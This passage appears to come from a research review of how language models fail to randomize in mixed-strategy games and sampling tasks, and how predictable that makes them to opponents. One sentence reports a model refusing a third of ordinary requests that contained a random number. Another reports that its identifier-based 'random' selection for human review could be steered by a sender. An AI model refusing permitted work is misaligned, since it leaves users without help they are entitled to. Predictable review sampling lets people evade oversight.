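| Gemma 4 31B | 99.8% | 99.7% | 16.2% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.4% | 99.4% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 97.2% | 96.9% | 47.4% | 46.9% |

With the largest prize, all six models picked top at least 95% of the time, and 96% of Goeree and Holt's human subjects also picked top. An opponent who knew this would always pick right. The row player would then get about 1 per game instead of its equilibrium payoff of 1.875, and would almost never collect the prize of 8.

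The models usually got the theory right. Foster read a sample of 68 replies from the games with the two larger prizes. In all 48 replies from Gemma, Qwen and Haiku, the model worked out the equilibrium mix, nearly always correctly, and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, and continued, "But since I have to pick one".

Haiku and Gemma came close to the correct odds as column players, though without trying to randomize. Some of Haiku's replies chose right because the equilibrium mix plays it more often. Others concluded that both actions had the same expected payoff, and chose left because it gave the two players more in total. The choices were still mixed because the reasoning varied between runs. But even small errors can noticeably raise the opponent's payoff. Against a column player that picks left 16.7% of the time,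 a row player who always picks top expects 8 × 0.167 + 0.833, or about 2.17, which is 16% more than in equilibrium.

### Even odds that come from the prompt

When k is 2, both players should mix evenly. As row players, all six models picked top about half the time, but this was because of the order in which the prompts listed the actions, not because the models randomized. Foster wrote 12 versions of each prompt, with different letters for the actions and different orders, and top came first in half of the prompts. Gemma picked whichever action came first in all 1,440 of its replies as row player, and each of the three frontier models did so in at least 348 of 360.

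Anyone who had the prompt could predict these models' answers almost every time, even though the overall frequencies look like those of a fair coin.

Without reasoning, choices also depended on which letter labeled each action. Nemotron picked an action 48 percentage points more often when its letter was Z than when it was W.

*The Illusion of Randomness* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2025) found similar biases in rock-paper-scissors. The 20 models tested could state the equilibrium but didn't play it. The researchers then replaced the moves with meaningless labels to separate the effect of the options' order from that of their names. With these labels, OpenAI's o1 favored the first option, DeepSeek-V3 the middle one, and DeepSeek-R1 the first and last. Because the bias differs by model, identifying the model makes its moves easier to predict.

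Telling a language model to choose randomly can make its choices less random. In *Playing games with Large language models* (Vidler and Walsh, 2025), GPT-4o mini played rock-paper-scissors and chose rock 77% of the time on average across seven prompts. It chose rock 90% of the time when the prompt told it to choose randomly, and 87% when the prompt added that randomizing was the optimal strategy. At the average rates, an opponent who always chose paper would win 77% of rounds and lose 11%.

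### Following stated probabilities

In his second task, Foster told the model to choose one letter with a given probability and the other letter otherwise. There was no opponent and there were no prizes. He used nine probabilities from 1% to 99%.

With reasoning, Haiku and Gemini picked the likelier letter every time the odds were uneven. Luna picked the less likely one in 6 of 960 replies, when exact randomizing would have produced about 166. Across the nine probabilities, the six models missed the target by an average of 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points, compared with 15.4 for an agent that always picks the likelier letter and splits evenly when the odds are even.

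Foster also tested the three open-weight models without reasoning. Qwen did better that way, with an average error of 9.1 points instead of 18.4. Gemma did about equally badly either way (18.2 points without reasoning, 17.6 with it). Nemotron did worse, at 29.8 points instead of 18.7, because it then favored the letter named in the instruction, whatever that letter's probability. After reasoning, all three nearly always picked the likelier letter when the odds were uneven. A keyword search suggests that many replies described an imaginary draw, such as a coin landing on one side. About 65% of Gemma's replies contained such a phrase, yet Gemma never chose the less likely letter. Reasoning tends to end in a firm conclusion, so sampling adds almost no randomness when the model writes its answer.

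Foster cites two earlier studies with the same result. Yang and Zhang (2025) and Jang, Lee and Kim (2026) both found that models asked to sample from a stated distribution returned its most likely value. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found failures across several model families, sizes and prompting styles. But the stronger models could turn a random seed from outside into draws from the right distribution, which suggests that they lack a source of randomness.

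### What a record of past choices does

A model that can see its earlier choices might be able to correct how often it picks each option. To test this, Foster had each model make ten decisions in a row at the same stated odds, with its previous answers listed in the prompt.

At even odds, five of the six models moved to between 49% and 55%. They did it by alternating. These models switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, where a fair coin would switch half the time. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, which fair tosses would produce in only about 12. In matching pennies, a predictor who simply bet on a switch would earn between 0.6 and 0.98 of the stake per round. (Nemotron had the opposite habit. It switched only 41% of the time and chose the letter named in the instruction in 65% of its decisions.)

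At uneven odds, Gemma and Qwen filled quotas. When the prompt asked for a letter one third of the time, Gemma chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences. Independent draws would do this in only about 12. An observer who counted three appearances would know that the rest of the sequence was almost certainly the other letter. The frontier models and Nemotron mostly ignored their earlier choices and kept picking the likelier letter.

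Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, found the same alternation in a competitive game. They had four older open models play 50 rounds of matching pennies. When asked only for an action, Llama-3-70B and two large Qwen2.5 models closely matched the equilibrium frequencies by alternating often, while the smaller Llama-3-8B drifted towards a single action. In games between two of the larger models, both players' frequencies were almost exactly at equilibrium, but one player could still finish up to 64 points ahead.

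Foster cites an earlier version of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's paper as showing that models settle on one action almost every time in matching pennies, but in the current version only the smallest model does this. Unlike Foster, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also told the models that the equilibrium was a fifty-fifty mix and showed them the history of play, both of which would encourage alternation.

### Why a higher temperature doesn't solve it

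Raising the temperature can bring the odds closer to even, but it can't change which letter is more likely, and it does little when one letter already has nearly all the probability. A letter with a probability of 99.9% at temperature 1 still has a probability of about 97% at temperature 2.

Foster varied the temperature for the open-weight models when they answered without reasoning. At a temperature of 0.25, Qwen nearly always gave the same answer to 122 of the 216 game prompts. At the highest usable temperature, it did so for 2. Gemma's count fell only from 201 to 152.

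The extra variation also pushed choice frequencies towards one half when the right frequency was something else. As column player with the largest prize, Gemma picked left 31.7% of the time, up from 28.1% and further from the equilibrium of 12.5%. Qwen's error on stated probabilities fell from 17.6 points to 9.1 at temperature 1, then stopped falling. At still higher temperatures the models began to break down, and at temperature 2, 13% of Gemma's replies in the game were invalid.

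### A random-number tool

In another part of the experiment, the models could call a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. They decided whether to call it and how to use the number. The table compares their performance with and without the tool. To measure how exploitable a model was, Foster used half of its replies to each prompt to choose the opponent's best action, then calculated what that action would earn against the other half. The last two columns show how much those earnings exceed the opponent's equilibrium payoff.

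| | Error on stated probabilities, no tool | With tool | Opponent's gain in the game, no tool | With tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 points | 2.1 | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 56.2% | 13.7% |

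The tool almost completely fixed the second step. The remaining errors of 1 to 3 points are about what chance would produce in samples of this size. The models nearly always chose the named letter if the number was below the stated probability.

In the game, the opponent still gains about 4% to 14% against four of the six models, for different reasons. Gemma had the smallest error when told the odds, but it called the tool in 98% of its decisions when k was 2 and only 7% when k was 4 or 8. Gemini also used the tool less as the prize grew, down to 38% of decisions at the largest prize. Nemotron called the tool in 94% of its decisions at the larger prizes, but it used the wrong odds. As column player, it picked left 33% of the time when the correct rate was 25%, and 31% of the time when the correct rate was 12.5%.

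Haiku used the tool in 99% of its games, and its choices were statistically indistinguishable from the equilibrium at both larger prizes. The estimated gain against Luna is about the same as against Qwen, but Foster collected a quarter as many replies from the frontier models, so he couldn't rule out a true gain against Luna of zero, or one as high as 9%.

An earlier paper, *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025), also separated the decision to randomize from the ability to do it. In its horse-racing game, each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7 and uses each horse once. In every round, both players choose a horse at the same time, and the player with the faster horse scores a point. Choosing at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy. Before each round, the system privately offered each model a randomly chosen horse.

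The two weaker models, GPT-4.1 mini and ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro, tended to ignore the offer even when the prompt told them that random choice was the equilibrium. GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash used it much more after that hint, at least when they played each other. Against the weaker models, they chose their own horses and exploited the opponent's habits, which is reasonable against a player who isn't trying to predict them. Each pair of models played only ten tournaments per prompt, so the details are uncertain. The results still make an informative contrast with GPT-4o mini, which had no random numbers to use and did not benefit from being told to randomize.

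### The effect of training

Developers first train a language model to continue text, which produces a base model. They then train it further to follow instructions and behave well, a step researchers often call alignment. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four aligned versions, at two model sizes.

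When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the aligned models strongly favored 7. The base model also chose 7 most often, but its answers were much closer to even. When asked for ten numbers in a row, the aligned models usually avoided repeating any. The base model's lists most often contained three repeats, as truly random lists of this kind do.

The researchers also had the models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that could read the probability of each move and always played the move that beats the most likely one. This is mixed-strategy simulation, and an agent that chose each move with equal probability would break even against it. Over 500 games of ten rounds each, the larger base model won 34% of rounds and lost 49%. Meta's own aligned version of the same model won 17% and lost 67%. The aligned versions also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a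 loss, and in some rounds Meta's version was almost certain to play a particular move.

In a hiding game with seven places, an agent that hid at random would escape 86% of the time. The larger base model escaped 76% of the time, and Meta's aligned version escaped 31%. Larger models weren't reliably better. When each version generated single random numbers, the results were less evenly distributed at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion.

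So alignment is part of the problem, but a base model would also lose steadily to a predictor who knew its probabilities. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos looked for a cause inside the models. They found a pattern in Llama-3-8B's internal activity that controls whether it cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma. By adjusting the pattern's strength, they could move the probability of cooperation from 0 to 92.5%. The same pattern had no reliable effect in matching pennies, so it doesn't explain why models fail to randomize there.

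Their behavioral results do fit the other evidence that wording matters more than payoffs. The three larger models always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma when the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", but not when they were called "Circle" and "Square". The researchers also generated 12 games with random payoffs and only a mixed equilibrium, and none of the four models came close to that equilibrium in any of them.

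### How people compare

People aren't naturally good at randomizing either. According to Foster's summary of the research, the average frequencies of players' choices in laboratory games often approach the equilibrium mix, but individual players depart from it. Professional tennis players and footballers taking penalties, who play the same game repeatedly for high stakes, come closer to the equilibrium mix.

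People share several of the models' habits, including favoring 7 and avoiding repeats. But when the odds are stated, people tend to match the probabilities, choosing the less likely option some of the time, whereas the reasoning models nearly always choose the more likely one.

A difference that matters more to a predictor is that copies of one language model mostly share the same habits, whereas people have different habits and so can look well mixed as a group.

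### Random numbers that are already in the prompt

Some models find a source of randomness without a tool. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested several models on a task in which each member of a group decides, without communicating, whether to take part. The group does best if a certain fraction, such as one third, takes part. Each prompt also contained an identifier, a long string of digits and letters like those software uses to label records.

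GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash usually treated the identifier as a number and took part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. For example, an agent following this rule takes part if its identifier starts with 2 (about an eighth of the way up the range) but not if it starts with c (about three-quarters of the way up). Smaller or older models followed a weaker version of this rule, or took part when the number was divisible by 3. With random identifiers, the models that used the threshold would take part about 29% to 33% of the time, close to the target.

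Different prompts explain why this looks inconsistent with Foster's finding that models given one-third odds almost always choose the likelier letter. His prompts contained only the instructions, so a model had no random-looking material to work with. When Ezaki and colleagues removed the identifiers and told the models to take part with probability 1/3, they got the same result as Foster. Sol took part 3% of the time and Gemini never did.

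A model that uses an identifier in this way is purifying its strategy, since its choice depends on the identifier and looks random to anyone who can't see that identifier. The researchers also gave each agent a private random number between 0 and 1. In all 768 answers, Sol, Gemini and GPT-6 Luna took part exactly when the number was below one third.

But identifiers are rarely secret, and different agents may see the same one. When four copies of Sol saw a shared identifier, they all made the same choice in 91% of groups, compared with the 19% expected if they had chosen independently at the same rate. The figures for Gemini were 88% and 22%. Telling each agent to choose at random and independently of the others made unanimous choices less common, but they still occurred in 61% of Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's.

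Identifiers can also be less random than they look. One common type starts with the time of its creation, so identifiers made around the same date begin with nearly the same digits. In 2026, these digits put the number near the bottom of the range, and 95% of Sol's agents took part when given such identifiers, instead of a third. Sol also used identifiers when its instructions explicitly asked it to pick customer requests at random for human review. A sender who controlled the identifiers could therefore avoid review.

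### A private number with no instructions

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (November 2026), the same researchers, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, tested whether private information helps when nobody tells the agents what it is for. At the end of the experiment, nine agents each need to send a job to one of two servers at the same time. Server A can handle six jobs and server B two. If all nine choose A, only six jobs get done, and any one agent would do better by switching to B. If each agent independently chooses A with the same probability, they can complete at most 7.4 jobs on average, which happens when that probability is about 74%.

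All nine copies of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had seen evidence that A had just come back into service, and they chose A every time. The researchers then added a private random number to each prompt, without explanation, and Sol's average rose from 6.0 jobs to 7.5. Sol chose B in 44 of the 66 cases where the number was above 0.7, and never when it was below.

To test whether the numbers mattered because they differed within a group, the researchers gave some groups nine different numbers and others the same number nine times. Both kinds of group drew on the same overall set of numbers, so the individual prompts were identical and only the grouping changed.

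| | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 jobs | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

Sol chose A about equally often in the last two columns, 160 times out of 216 with shared numbers and 158 with different ones. The agents' overall odds of choosing A were therefore nearly the same, and results improved because their choices were no longer correlated.

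Haiku and Luna hardly used the number. Luna had followed a private number perfectly in the October experiment, but that prompt gave a target of one third, and Luna was reasoning at a high setting. Here it had no target and did little or no reasoning. Haiku could also use the number if told how. When the prompt told agents with numbers below 0.22 to choose B and the rest to choose A, Haiku always complied, and its groups completed an average of 7.46 jobs.

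These agents were trying to avoid a crowd and had no opponent trying to predict them. Still, the experiment shows that private information can make some current models behave as if they were mixing, without a tool or a rule. But developers can't assume this will happen, because two of the four models in the table barely used the number, and a fifth model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused a third of the requests that contained one.

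### How well can one model predict another?

Foster tested how well a copy of a model predicts it by measuring how often two replies to the same prompt agreed. With reasoning and no tool, copies playing as row player agreed at least 90% of the time in every case except Gemini at the middle prize, where the rate was 57%. In ordinary matching pennies, a predictor who is right 90% of the time earns an average of 0.8 per round. With the tool, agreement fell to about one half for Haiku, Luna and Nemotron, as expected when two copies choose independently and with even odds. Gemma's copies still agreed 93% to 98% of the time at the larger prizes, where Gemma rarely used the tool.

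A predictor can sometimes do almost as well with a different model from the agent's. When Ezaki and colleagues compared models on the same identifiers, Sol and two versions of Gemini agreed in 91% to 95% of answers, compared with the 53% expected if their choices were unrelated. They agreed because they used the same threshold rule, and models with other rules agreed less. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and they chose the identifiers to tell the rules apart, so agreement in ordinary use may be different. Still, an agent's owner can't count on a secret model name to keep the agent's choices private.

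Models are less reliable when they have to predict by reasoning about the opponent. In Foster's game, Gemini as row player usually predicted that the column player would pick left often enough to make top worthwhile. But as column player at the two larger prizes, Gemini always picked right, because it expected the row player to go for the big prize. If Gemini played a copy of itself at those prizes, it would therefore predict its opponent correctly as column player but usually not as row player. The prompt didn't say that the opponent was a copy, but a single test run as column player would have corrected the mistake.

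With suitable instructions, models can predict people's choices in games they haven't seen. Manning and Horton (2026, *General Social Agents*) gave GPT-4o written descriptions of different levels of strategic reasoning and chose the mixture of descriptions that best fitted earlier experiments. In 1,500 new games, the resulting agents assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as GPT-4o did without these instructions. They also did better than predictions based on equilibrium.

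Current models may be better at finding patterns in others' play than at avoiding them in their own. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (2026), people and several frontier models played rock-paper-scissors against programs with fixed, exploitable strategies. The models won more often than the people because they spotted the patterns sooner, probably by tracking more of the opponent's past moves. An opponent like this could exploit an agent that alternates or fills quotas.
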